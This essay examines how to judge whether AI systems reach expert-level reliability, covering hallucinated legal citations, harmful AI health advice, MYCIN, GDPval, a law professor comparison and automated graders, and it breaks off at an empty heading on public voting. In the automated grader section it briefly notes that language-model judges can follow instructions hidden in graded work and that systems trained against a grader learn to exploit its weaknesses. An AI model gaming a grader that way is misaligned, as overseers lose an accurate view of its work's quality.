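# How to judge whether AI has reached expert-level reliability, and what a fair test requires

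## What expert-level reliability means and who judges it

An AI system has expert-level reliability on a defined task if it does the task at least as well as qualified humans and makes serious errors no more often than they do. Hospitals, law firms, courts and individuals now have to decide whether particular systems have reached this level, because the answer determines how much people need to check the output. Many people who want to rely on a system lack the training to judge its work, and those who have the training disagree about how to judge it.

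One filing in a Washington state court illustrates the difficulty. Judge Wilson, who describes it in Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, believes a chatbot wrote it. The litigant, who had no lawyer, evidently thought it good enough to file. Judge Wilson found that it cited and described the law accurately, but that none of that law was relevant to the case.

A layperson, meaning someone without training in the task being judged, could have checked a good part of that document. A quick search shows whether a cited case exists, but checking whether it supports the claim takes longer because someone has to read the opinion. National Law Review's *When the Robot Lies* describes Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue, in which Judge Nina Wang went through the citations of another litigant without a lawyer. She suspected that the litigant had used AI but had not established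 it. Some citations named the wrong court. Others identified a real case correctly but misdescribed it, in one instance giving the opposite of its outcome.

The filing before Judge Wilson would have passed both checks. She still had to decide whether the authorities it cited helped with this dispute. That requires knowing which legal issues decide the dispute, which is presumably what the litigant wanted from the chatbot. Judge Wilson could make that judgment, but she could not tell from one filing how often the chatbot goes wrong or whether asking it the same question the next day would have produced a better brief. Even with her legal training, she would need a record of many cases to know that.

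### Quality, serious errors and consistency

The word "reliable" covers at least three properties: the quality of a system's typical work, how often it makes serious errors, and how consistent its results are when someone repeats the task. People who argue about a system often have different properties in mind. A serious error is one that would cause real harm if someone used the work unchecked. One example comes from the Guardian, which tested health queries on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, and asked charities and medical experts to review the answers, as Search Engine Journal reports. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this completely incorrect. She explained that a patient who followed the advice might take in too few calories, struggle to gain weight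 and then be unable to tolerate chemotherapy or potentially life-saving surgery, according to LiFO's *Η επισκόπηση AI της Google μπορεί να θέσει τους ανθρώπους σε κίνδυνο*.

Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the vast majority of its summaries are accurate. Tangermann, in *Google's AI Overviews Caught Giving Dangerous "Health" Advice*, adds that the same prompt could bring up completely different responses, which alarmed some people who saw them. Google and its critics could all be right, because Google's claim is about typical summaries, Jewell's objection is about a serious error, and the concern over changing responses is about consistency.

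To illustrate this separation, suppose a clinic wants a system to write letters telling a patient's family doctor what to do after a hospital stay. Specialists give each of 1,000 letters a score out of 100 and count the letters that would harm the patient if the family doctor followed them. They then have the system write each letter again from the same record and note how often both versions recommend the same next step.

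| | Average mark | Letters with a serious error, per 1,000 | Same recommendation the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified doctors | 80 | 2 | 92% |
| System A | 88 | 10 | 95% |
| System B | 81 | 2 | 70% |
| System C | 74 | 1 | 98% |

System A writes better letters than the doctors do but makes five times as many dangerous mistakes. Those mistakes barely lower its average mark. If 990 letters earn 89 marks each and the other ten earn zero, the mean is still 88. System B matches the doctors on marks and harm, but when it writes a second letter for the same record, its recommendation changes for three records in ten. Both letters may be defensible (a check-up in two weeks, a check-up in four), but two patients with the same record receive different care, and a specialist who approves one letter has less evidence about the next. System C is safe and consistent, but its letters are worse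 than a doctor's. A vendor could truthfully advertise each system as better than doctors at something, but none has reached expert-level reliability, which requires quality, safety and consistency together. The error counts are also uncertain, since 1,000 letters are too few to distinguish a rate of one dangerous mistake per 1,000 from a rate of two.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn similar distinctions into measurements for AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software tools. To measure consistency of outcome, they run each task several times and compute (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, then average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0.36 if it succeeds in eight runs out of ten, and 0 if it succeeds in half. A task also scores 1 if the agent always fails,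 so a high consistency score does not mean the agent performs well. They measure the severity of constraint violations separately and leave it out of their overall score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They also count robustness (stable performance when conditions or wording change) and predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success) as parts of reliability.

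Some failures fall under more than one heading. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had members of the British public work through medical scenarios with language models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4o. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The advice was inconsistent, and for the second person it would also have been a serious error. Under Rabanser and colleagues' scheme, this might count as a failure of robustness, because the two messages differed slightly. But a person with a sudden headache can't know which wording will get the right answer, so it makes sense to count stability under trivial rewording as part of consistency.

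### Laypeople, domain experts and experts in AI

A domain expert is someone trained and experienced in the task being judged. Judge Wilson, for example, is a domain expert on court motions but presumably a layperson on the diet of cancer patients. Nobody is an expert on every subject that a general-purpose chatbot will answer questions about.

People without training rely on other signs. In the interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), ChatGPT users said they could generally spot a wrong answer if they already knew the subject. Otherwise, some searched Google, some went by whether the answer felt logical, and one became suspicious when a sentence was worded oddly. A participant whom Bean and colleagues asked to explain a choice said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A web search is a real check, within the limits that the Colorado case showed. Fluency and confidence are much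 weaker evidence, because a system can sound fluent and confident when it is wrong. Judge Wendy Beetlestone told Law360 about litigants who answer a motion to dismiss with an AI-written reply that explains why the court should dismiss their own case. They file these replies because they cannot tell a good argument from a bad one.

Domain experts can spot errors that non-experts would miss. Those who took part in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) deliberately tested what a scholarly question-answering system could do, and preferred that it admit ignorance rather than attempt an unreliable answer. One noticed that an answer treated two mutually exclusive states as compatible, a contradiction that someone outside the field would not see. But experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching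 videos and asked experts to verify the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct assessments.

Experts in AI know how developers train a system, how its output varies with the prompt, and how test questions can leak into training data. This knowledge matters for designing a test, and domain experts often have none of it, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer in medicine, law or mathematics is right. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. His claim relied on a website that listed the problems as open. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the site, replied that GPT-5 had found references to existing papers that solved them, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus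 for Hype*. The Decoder explains that "open" on his site meant only that he personally did not know of a solution.

Mark Sellke, who wrote the earlier post that Weil amplified, is himself a mathematician, so this was not simply a case of programmers straying into mathematics. The missing knowledge was a narrow detail about how one specialist keeps one list. Domain knowledge is full of such details, and general ability does not supply them. The episode concerns one claim about one model, so it is no guide to what later systems can do in mathematics. Familiarity with AI does not seem to protect a person's judgement in other ways either. The participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) had high levels of AI expertise and used AI often, but when they assessed arguments for fallacies, labels naming a human or an AI as the source still swayed them.

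### Declaring the level reached too early or too late

A judge of any of these kinds can declare that a system has reached expert level before it has, or keep denying it after it has. Both mistakes cause harm, often to people other than the judge.

Courts have documented the harm from trusting AI too early better than most institutions. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a New York trademark case in which the defence lawyer put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the sixty cases it cited did not exist. After further false citations in later filings, Judge Failla entered a default judgment, so the client lost the case because of the lawyer's conduct. The lawyer also had to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*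 reports that the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award that relied exclusively on invented and irrelevant authorities, which left the parties without the decision they had sought. The harm also extends to other people waiting for a hearing. Judge Wilson told Law360 that a litigant who might once have filed one or two motions can now file ten in twenty minutes.

Courts can count these errors because judges and opponents read every filing and write down what they find. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites a database by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin with 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound, so the rise may reflect more use rather than worse systems. When AI health advice harms someone, no record exists outside the platform and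 no independent researcher can measure the consequences, according to Menczer's *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026). The public learns of single cases when a doctor happens to write one up. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* describes a 60-year-old man who consulted the chatbot before changing his diet, took sodium bromide for three months and arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations.

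Declaring AI reliable too late mainly harms people who have no expert to turn to. Jean Laprade, aged 74, defended himself without a lawyer in a Quebec civil case and filed citations that did not exist. Irish Legal News' *Quebec judge fines septuagenarian for using AI in submissions* reports that he had to pay C$5,000, that he apologised, and that he said he could not have defended himself without AI. Justice Luc Morin accepted that Laprade had meant to defend himself as best he could, but wrote that he "must bear alone all the opprobrium", as quoted by CKOM. Laprade was harmed by trusting a system too early, but if his account is right, a rule that kept such systems from the public until they matched a lawyer would have left him unable to defend himself.

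Menczer lists comparable benefits in health: plain-language explanations, at any hour, for people who face language or literacy barriers. The loss of these benefits is even harder to trace than a harmful answer, because courts and clinics don't record the claims people never bring or the questions they never ask. Companies that sell an AI system also gain from an early verdict, while professions that sell the same service gain from a delay.

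### How to settle the question

The usual way to avoid both mistakes is a threshold test, which has a pass mark and is meant to settle whether a system has reached a stated level. It requires a human baseline, the measured human performance with which testers compare the AI. It often also requires a ground truth, the answer or outcome that testers treat as correct when scoring. In Bean and colleagues' study, three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed unanimously on the correct course of action. Before the test, the testers also fix the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest shortfall against the human baseline that still counts as a pass.

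When a task has no answer key, testers use judges. In a blind comparison, a judge assesses two pieces of work without knowing who or what produced either. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the AI's work, and interpreting it requires knowing how ties were counted. If judges prefer the AI in 35 of 100 comparisons, prefer the human in 35 and call 30 ties, the win rate is 35% if only wins count and 65% if ties are included. Inter-rater agreement is how often independent judges give the same verdict on the same work. Automation bias and algorithm aversion can both distort verdicts. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs, as the lawyer in Flycatcher did. Algorithm aversion is rating or using advice less because it comes from a machine.

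The central dispute is over who or what should decide whether work meets an expert standard. Some people would leave the decision to fellow experts who do not know whether a person or a machine did the work. These experts can spot the irrelevant authority and the impossible combination of states, and professions already admit their human members in much this way. Others would leave it to the people who use the work, because they know what they need it for and live with the result. This approach requires deciding who counts as a user, since the Washington filing had at least two, the litigant who submitted it and the judge who had to read it. A third view is that neither group's opinion is enough and that the decision should rest on measured results, such as whether the patient recovered or the proof holds. However, many tasks produce no clear outcome for years, and somebody still has to choose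 what to measure.

Much of this disagreement depends on questions that evidence can address. If people without expertise can recognise expert work, the case for letting users judge is much stronger. The case for letting experts judge is weaker if they mark work down because they suspect a machine produced it or because their own livelihood is at stake. Measurement also raises open questions about which human performance should set the standard, and whether we can infer anything from good average work about the rare errors that cause harm.

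## The view that fellow experts should judge, without knowing who did the work

In much professional work, nobody can write down the correct answers in advance. Two competent doctors can choose different drugs for the same patient before the laboratory results arrive, and two competent lawyers can give different advice on the same contract. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, Sarath Sanga of Yale Law School says of legal reasoning that "two opposing arguments can both be good." For such work, "expert level" has to mean the level that members of a profession would accept from one another.

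Professionals already apply this standard when they mark examinations, review papers and supervise junior colleagues, so an obvious way to test an AI system is to have them judge its work alongside human work. Hiding the author stops a judge from rewarding or punishing work because a machine produced it. Including human work keeps the comparison useful even when a judge is harsh, because that judge will mark down the human work too.

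Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues support this view in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) with research on the psychology of expertise. They write that a novice might judge medical advice on its tone or length, whereas a clinician will check whether it gets the urgency right. They also cite Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is sound when a field has regularities to learn and experts have had long practice with feedback. The view is weaker in fields that don't meet these conditions, such as long-range political forecasting. Experts have a poor record there, so it is doubtful that a panel of them could judge a machine's forecasts well.

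Experts also disagree in fields where they are clearly competent. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites an experiment in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had an intraclass correlation of 0.58 with the others', where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If 0.58 is the reliability of one grader, adding judges raises it, and the standard formula for averaging gives 0.87 for the mean of five. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ from judge to judge, not a prejudice that the whole profession shares.

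### MYCIN's ten meningitis cases

Researchers were using this method decades before language models existed. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for serious infections. They had found an earlier evaluation hard to interpret, partly because it was not blinded and partly because the specialists disagreed about the best treatment for each patient.

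For the new test, a physician who did not know the program's methods picked ten patients with meningitis from the records of a county hospital. The cases were chosen to be difficult and included tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial disease. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed drugs for each patient based on a written summary that stopped before treatment began. The people could consult any book and take as long as they liked. Yu and colleagues added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

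Eight infectious-disease specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They did not know who the prescribers were or that one of them was a program. For each case they first made their own recommendation, then classed each prescription as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The first two count as "acceptable" here.

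| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases where most judges found it acceptable (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 | 5 | 0 |
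| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 amount to 65%, while the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5% from the same judges. Without that comparison, MYCIN's score would look poor for a program that treats meningitis, since the judges rejected about a third of its prescriptions. MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings, which means little with ten cases. The result is better evidence that MYCIN matched Stanford's specialists than that it beat them. Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as their main limitation and explain that the judges didn't have time for many more.

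MYCIN also failed a case because the judges disagreed with one another. It prescribed penicillin for a patient with meningococcal meningitis, as had four of the eight judges, all national experts. The other four had added a second drug, chloramphenicol, and they rated penicillin alone as not acceptable, although the category "acceptable alternative" existed for this kind of difference. That left MYCIN one vote short of a majority.

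The last column of the table counts missed treatable infections, which is closer to a measured result, and it doesn't always match the judges' opinion. The first faculty specialist was rated near the top but missed a treatable infection, while the fifth was rated near the bottom and missed none. Yu and colleagues argue that counting missed infections isn't enough, because a doctor can avoid them by prescribing too much. The doctors who treated these patients missed none, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. Expert judges can take overprescribing into account.

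### Feigenbaum's test

Feigenbaum (2003), in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, proposed a more demanding examination, a version of the Turing test that measures the quality of reasoning. He had spent decades building expert systems, programs that use a large store of specialist knowledge to solve problems in one field. In Turing's original test, a judge decides whether hidden behaviour is human. In Feigenbaum's version, the judge is a member of the US National Academies who questions two hidden players, a fellow member and a computer, about the judge's own field. The judge can set problems and ask for explanations or theories, and then has to say which player is the fellow member.

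The contest takes place in three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. The computer passes if the judge in at least one field cannot reliably tell it from the human. Feigenbaum suggests repeating the game to improve the statistics but doesn't say how many rounds to play, and the result depends heavily on that number. Suppose each judge plays ten rounds and has a 70% chance of picking out the computer in each. To beat chance at the usual 5% level, a judge needs at least nine correct answers, which each judge would get only about 15% of the time. All three would do so about three times in a thousand, so the computer would almost certainly pass even though every judge can usually identify it.

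Asking whether the judge can tell the players apart can also give the wrong result. A system that did excellent work in a recognisable style would fail, and one that imitated a specialist's mistakes could pass. Feigenbaum himself noted that an "ultraintelligent" computer would be easy to identify because it would offer theories that no human had reached. More recent tests therefore ask judges which piece of work is better, but they have mostly given up the judge's ability to ask follow-up questions, which was the best feature of his design.

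### GDPval

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied blind comparison to office work on a much larger scale. They work at OpenAI, whose models were among those tested. From each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. GPT-4o labeled every task in a US government database of occupations as digital or not, and the researchers weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its weighted work was digital. The 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

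Professionals from these occupations then wrote tasks based on work they had done. They averaged 14 years of experience and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the product the professional delivered, such as a document, spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Each of the 1,320 tasks went through at least three human reviews before it was accepted. Patwardhan and colleagues used 220 of them, five per occupation, for human grading.

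Other professionals from the same occupation graded the work. They saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled products, which they ranked. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. Suppose they only pick a winner, most professionals would favour one of the two products, and every comparison is equally hard. If each grader sides with most professionals with probability *q*, two graders agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Setting this to 0.71 gives a *q* of about 0.82. A single grader would then disagree with most professionals nearly one time in five, and a majority of three graders about one time in twelve. One expert's verdict on one piece of work is therefore weak evidence, though an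 average over hundreds of tasks can still be precise.

Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did best of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues graded in 2025, winning or tying in 47.6% of cases. They also write that models matched or beat the experts in just over half of the tasks, and do not explain the difference. They describe the models as approaching parity with experts, but when ties count in a system's favour, parity is above 50%. All seven models are now old, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models had been improving roughly linearly on these tasks, so the 2025 scores do not show how a current system compares.

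The results also varied with the file format. GPT-5 did better on plain text, and Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Graders liked Claude's products mainly for their appearance and GPT-5's mainly for their accuracy. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. A prompt that told the model to check its work and inspect its layouts removed the squares, cut the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%, and raised the win rate by five percentage points. Graders were right to count the squares, since a client would reasonably object to them. But a single preference combines appearance with substance, and a hospital or law firm may care far more about substance. The formats also came from different occupations, and Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through its own interface so it could use a file-creation feature, so skill doesn't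 fully explain the difference between the models.

The blinding was imperfect too. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but did not change the writing style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders could have guessed that a machine had done the work, and if they were biased against machines, this could have affected their judgments.

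A larger limitation is that each task is fully specified. The request contains the context, the system gets one attempt, and nobody has to speak to a client or a colleague. Models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. In ordinary practice, working out what the problem is can be much of the job, so a test that explains the problem in advance may miss failures such as citing accurate but irrelevant law, as in the filing before Judge Wilson.

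### Law professors and short answers to students

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind comparison in a field where judgement matters more than recall. The researchers invited all sixty professors who had taught contract law from a particular casebook in the previous four years, and sixteen took part. The participants were more likely than the full group to have tenure and to teach at a leading law school. They also appear to be co-authors of the paper, which lists sixteen academics from fourteen other universities alongside its Stanford team.

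The professors submitted questions that first-year students might ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Ten were about particular cases or statutes, ten about legal doctrines, ten about hypothetical situations and ten about policy. In one hypothetical, a man promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race, then shouts "I REVOKE!" when the swimmers are halfway, and the question is whether the winner can still claim the prize. Each professor answered ten questions written by colleagues. The researchers asked them to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research.

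Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM, which had access to the casebook, answered the same questions. Salinas and colleagues tried to make the answers look alike. They standardised the typography and told both systems to avoid bullet points and write 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if the question needed it. They took this range from sample answers the professors had written earlier. They left in friendly openings, such as praise for a good question, because the professors used them too.

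The professors then made 2,918 comparisons, some between a professor's answer and an AI system's, and some between the two systems' answers. They never judged their own answers. Each time, they chose the answer they would rather give to a student, with no ties allowed. When comparing an AI's answer with a colleague's, they preferred the AI's 75.33% of the time. Each of the sixteen professors preferred the AI's answer at least 56% of the time. The AI's advantage was about the same for hypotheticals as for recall questions. The best professor won 51% of comparisons against the AI systems and the worst won 3%, so a system that matched the best professor was far ahead of some of the others.

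Judges could also flag an answer as bad enough to hinder a student's learning. On average, 12.06% of the judges who saw a professor's answer flagged it, compared with 3.53% for an AI answer. Individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so the professor flagged least often did better than either system. The flags are useful because a win rate doesn't show whether a losing answer was slightly worse or dangerous. But a muddled explanation could earn a flag as easily as a false statement of law, so the flags are not a count of serious errors.

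Length could explain part of the preference, since longer answers won more often even though Salinas and colleagues had limited the range of lengths. But when they predicted the winner from length, readability, confidence of tone and other surface features, the AI systems won more often than predicted. The professors were also responding to something else in the answers, plausibly the content.

Salinas and colleagues also claim that the professors applied a shared professional standard, which the case for expert judges requires. Their main evidence is that judges agreed more often than the arithmetical minimum, given how often those judges chose the AI. This proves little, because agreement can never fall below that minimum and exceeds it whenever two or more judges are in the minority. A more informative comparison is with how often judges would agree if they chose independently. Gemini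 won 74% of comparisons on hypotheticals. Two judges who each picked it 74% of the time at random would agree about 62% of the time, and the professors agreed about 65% of the time. On policy questions they agreed about 77% of the time, compared with at most 65% if they had chosen independently. This is decent evidence of a shared standard on policy questions, which have the least determinate answers, but very little evidence of one on hypotheticals. The claim gets more support from their finding that professors were more likely to choose a human answer over the AI's when other judges had also rated that answer highly.

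The study covers a narrow part of what a law professor or a lawyer does. Nobody had to read a long file, find the relevant authorities, ask the student what had confused them or discover over several exchanges that the student was confused about something else. The professors also wrote their answers quickly. That is realistic for a queue of students after class, but it is weak evidence of what they would write with an hour and a library, both of which MYCIN's human competitors had. In trials, judges took about 45 seconds per comparison, which is enough to notice a clear and sensible answer but perhaps not a subtle mistake.

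An expert's preference also doesn't show that a student learned anything, as Salinas and colleagues acknowledge. *StudentBench* (2026) did measure learning, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an entrance test for graduate study. It also gives some reason to trust expert preferences. Students tended to dispute fewer of the answers from AI tutors whose practice problems experts preferred, with a rank correlation of 0.71 on the quantitative section. However, a disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, since the student may be mistaken.

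### When an automated grader can stand in for experts

Expert judges are slow and expensive. At an hour per comparison, grading one model on GDPval takes about 2,000 hours of professional time. Developers release new models faster than panels can grade them, so researchers increasingly train or prompt a language model to give the verdicts experts would give. This is reasonable when experts have already judged a sample of the same kind of work and the automated grader agrees with them about as well as they agree with one another. Even then, the grader may have problems that the agreement figure doesn't show.

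Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Under the same simple assumptions as before, the grader would match the profession's majority view about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for a single human. Adding a second and third human can correct some of the first one's mistakes, but running the same automated grader three times may repeat its mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human graders and do not regard theirs as a full substitute.

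Salinas and colleagues had better results with Llama-4 Maverick, a model made by Meta. They removed each professor's vote in turn and checked whether that professor, and then the model, agreed with the majority of the rest. The model agreed with the majority as often as the most typical professor did. They then used it to judge 42,652 comparisons involving newer systems, and it ranked every AI system above the professors' average. The order of the newer systems deserves less confidence than that overall result, because the professors had only judged answers from one another, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. Nobody checked whether the model's verdicts matched theirs on answers from other systems, such as Claude Opus 4.7, which it ranked first. High agreement is also easier to reach when one side usually wins. A grader that always chose the AI's answer would match about three quarters of the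 professors' individual verdicts between a human and an AI.

A grader can agree with experts about which answer is better and still misjudge whether an answer is good enough. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had language models sit a Polish legal qualifying examination, then gave GPT-4o the answers, the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o gave much higher marks than the human examiners did, chiefly because it rewarded the models' use of legal provisions and their flow of logic. *Savaal* (2025) reports similar leniency when GPT-4o assessed quiz questions about academic dissertations. The model rarely gave a low rating, and its correlation with the experts did not improve even after the researchers used software to optimise the prompt. Newer models may do better, but if a test has a pass mark, a lenient grader would pass systems that experts would fail.

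Goldfarb and colleagues think evaluations are missing the experts' reasoning. They interview senior practitioners about specific AI answers and ask what in each answer led to their verdict. They turn these interviews into explicit standards, which a second group of experts applies to a set of examples. They then adjust an automated judge until it reproduces the second group's labels, without changing the standards to suit the judge. They tested this on AI answers about the news. When two experts applied the standards to answers held back for testing, their agreement on neutrality was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automated judge scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus on F1, which combines the share of its positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The two figures are on different scales, so they don't show that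 the judge was more consistent than the experts. On the quality of sources, judges built this way substantially outperformed frontier models that didn't have the experts' standards.

These results come from Forum AI, which builds such judges. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that companies cannot credibly grade their own products, and this applies to Forum AI's judges too. Their method also has to reduce each disagreement to a single label, by majority vote if a larger group of experts still cannot agree. This may be harmless for most news sources, but in a case like MYCIN's penicillin prescription, where the specialists split four to four, a consensus label would train the automated judge to treat the view of half the specialists as wrong.

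A grader that closely matches experts' judgments today can also stop doing so. *SoK* lists known weaknesses of language models as judges: their verdicts vary between runs, they favour long answers, and they can follow instructions hidden in the work they are grading. A developer who trains a system against such a grader will teach it to exploit those weaknesses, even if unintentionally. The grader's scores would then rise while the experts' opinion of the work stayed the same, and the developer could notice this only by having experts judge a fresh sample of the new system's work.

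## The view that the people who use the work should judge

A rival view holds that the people who need the work should judge it. Grading by a panel of experts, or by an automated grader built to copy one, leaves those people out. No student told Salinas and colleagues which answer had helped them understand something, and no client opened the spreadsheets in GDPval.

Supporters of this view argue that users know what they need from the work. A client knows whether she wants to win a dispute or end it cheaply, and a patient knows which part of an explanation he didn't follow. An expert who reads only the file may not know either of these things. Users also have no professional standing to protect. A radiologist who says that a program reads scans as well as radiologists do lowers the value of her own training, while the patient only wants the scan read correctly. And users already decide which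 human experts to rely on. We let adults choose their own accountants, even though hardly any of them could check an accountant's work.

The case for this view contains two claims. One is that laypeople can tell, at least indirectly, whether a system works at an expert's level. The other is that they don't need to, because what matters to them is whether the work is useful. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

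### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) argues for the first claim. He imagines a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no opinions on the subject that she trusts. A juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses is in a similar position, but he can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how well she sees. For comparable checks on intellectual experts, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He was writing about people, but someone whose doctor and chatbot disagree has much the same problem.

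The arguments are the easiest evidence to get. Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check, from exoteric ones, which she can. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, so the novice seldom has a direct reason to accept its conclusion. She can still have an indirect one. If one speaker rebuts every point the other makes, and the other rebuts none of hers, the best explanation may be that she knows more. A layperson can stage such a debate between two AI systems in minutes. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also give them. Language models produce such replies on almost any subject and for either side, as Judge Beetlestone's litigants showed when they filed fluent arguments for dismissing their own cases. The layperson does better to look for mistakes she can check,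 such as a citation to a case that doesn't exist.

Agreement is also easy to get, but it is harder to interpret. Suppose expert X endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Her endorsement is then four times as likely if the claim is true, and a novice who started at even odds should become 80% confident. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply her odds by a further ratio:

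P(Y agrees with X | the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X | the claim is false)

If Y is as reliable as X and her errors are independent of X's, this ratio is also 4, and the novice's confidence rises to 94%. If Y repeats whatever X says, the ratio is 1 and the confidence stays at 80%. Goldman points out that this can happen even if Y doesn't always follow X. Her agreement adds nothing whenever she is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right.

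Developers train chatbots on overlapping text, so if a user asks five chatbots the same question, a mistake that is common in that text could appear in all five answers. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting opinions is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's proof makes an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right, a user can't tell how much five matching answers are worth without knowing how often the systems make the same mistakes, and she can't learn that from the answers.

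Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since the people who award them are satisfied that the trainee has mastered the methods and basic facts of the field. A layperson can find out that a system passed a bar examination or did well on GDPval. But an examination pass is probably weaker evidence about a system than about a person, because examiners designed the test for candidates who have also spent years in training and who tend to fail in familiar ways. A user who relies on a panel's results is also relying on the experts' judgment, so this evidence gives little support for leaving the experts out.

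Laypeople can often find evidence about experts' interests too. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Similarly, a layperson can notice that a developer published the test its own model passed, or that a critic of the system competes with it. Goldman is more worried about a bias that affects a whole discipline, because outsiders can hardly detect it and it makes the experts' agreement misleading.

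He thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction that people in Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130. In 2001 an ordinary person could only guess whether this was right, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on the day will know. So a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric later, when a novice can check who got it right in advance. Similarly, someone who could never have diagnosed a broken air conditioner can tell that it is running again. Luck is an unlikely explanation for a right answer when there were thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine that helps.

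A user can build this sort of record for an AI system when she runs the code it wrote or follows its instructions for fixing a tap. Users of one system could pool their results on a scale that no doctor's patients could match, but in practice most see only their own cases, and the developer may replace the model before they have seen many. Goldman allows a novice to extend her trust from proven experts to the people they train, but extending trust from an old model to its successor is riskier, since a new version can lose abilities the old one had. Some results also arrive too late or never reach the user, as when a family discovers a flaw in an AI-written will after the client has died.

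Goldman calls his conclusion mixed. Applied to AI systems, it favours users' judgement mainly where results appear soon and users can recognise them. In other cases, users can most easily obtain fluent arguments and agreement between systems, but this evidence is also the easiest to misread. Experiments are needed to measure how often laypeople catch errors.

### Public preference voting

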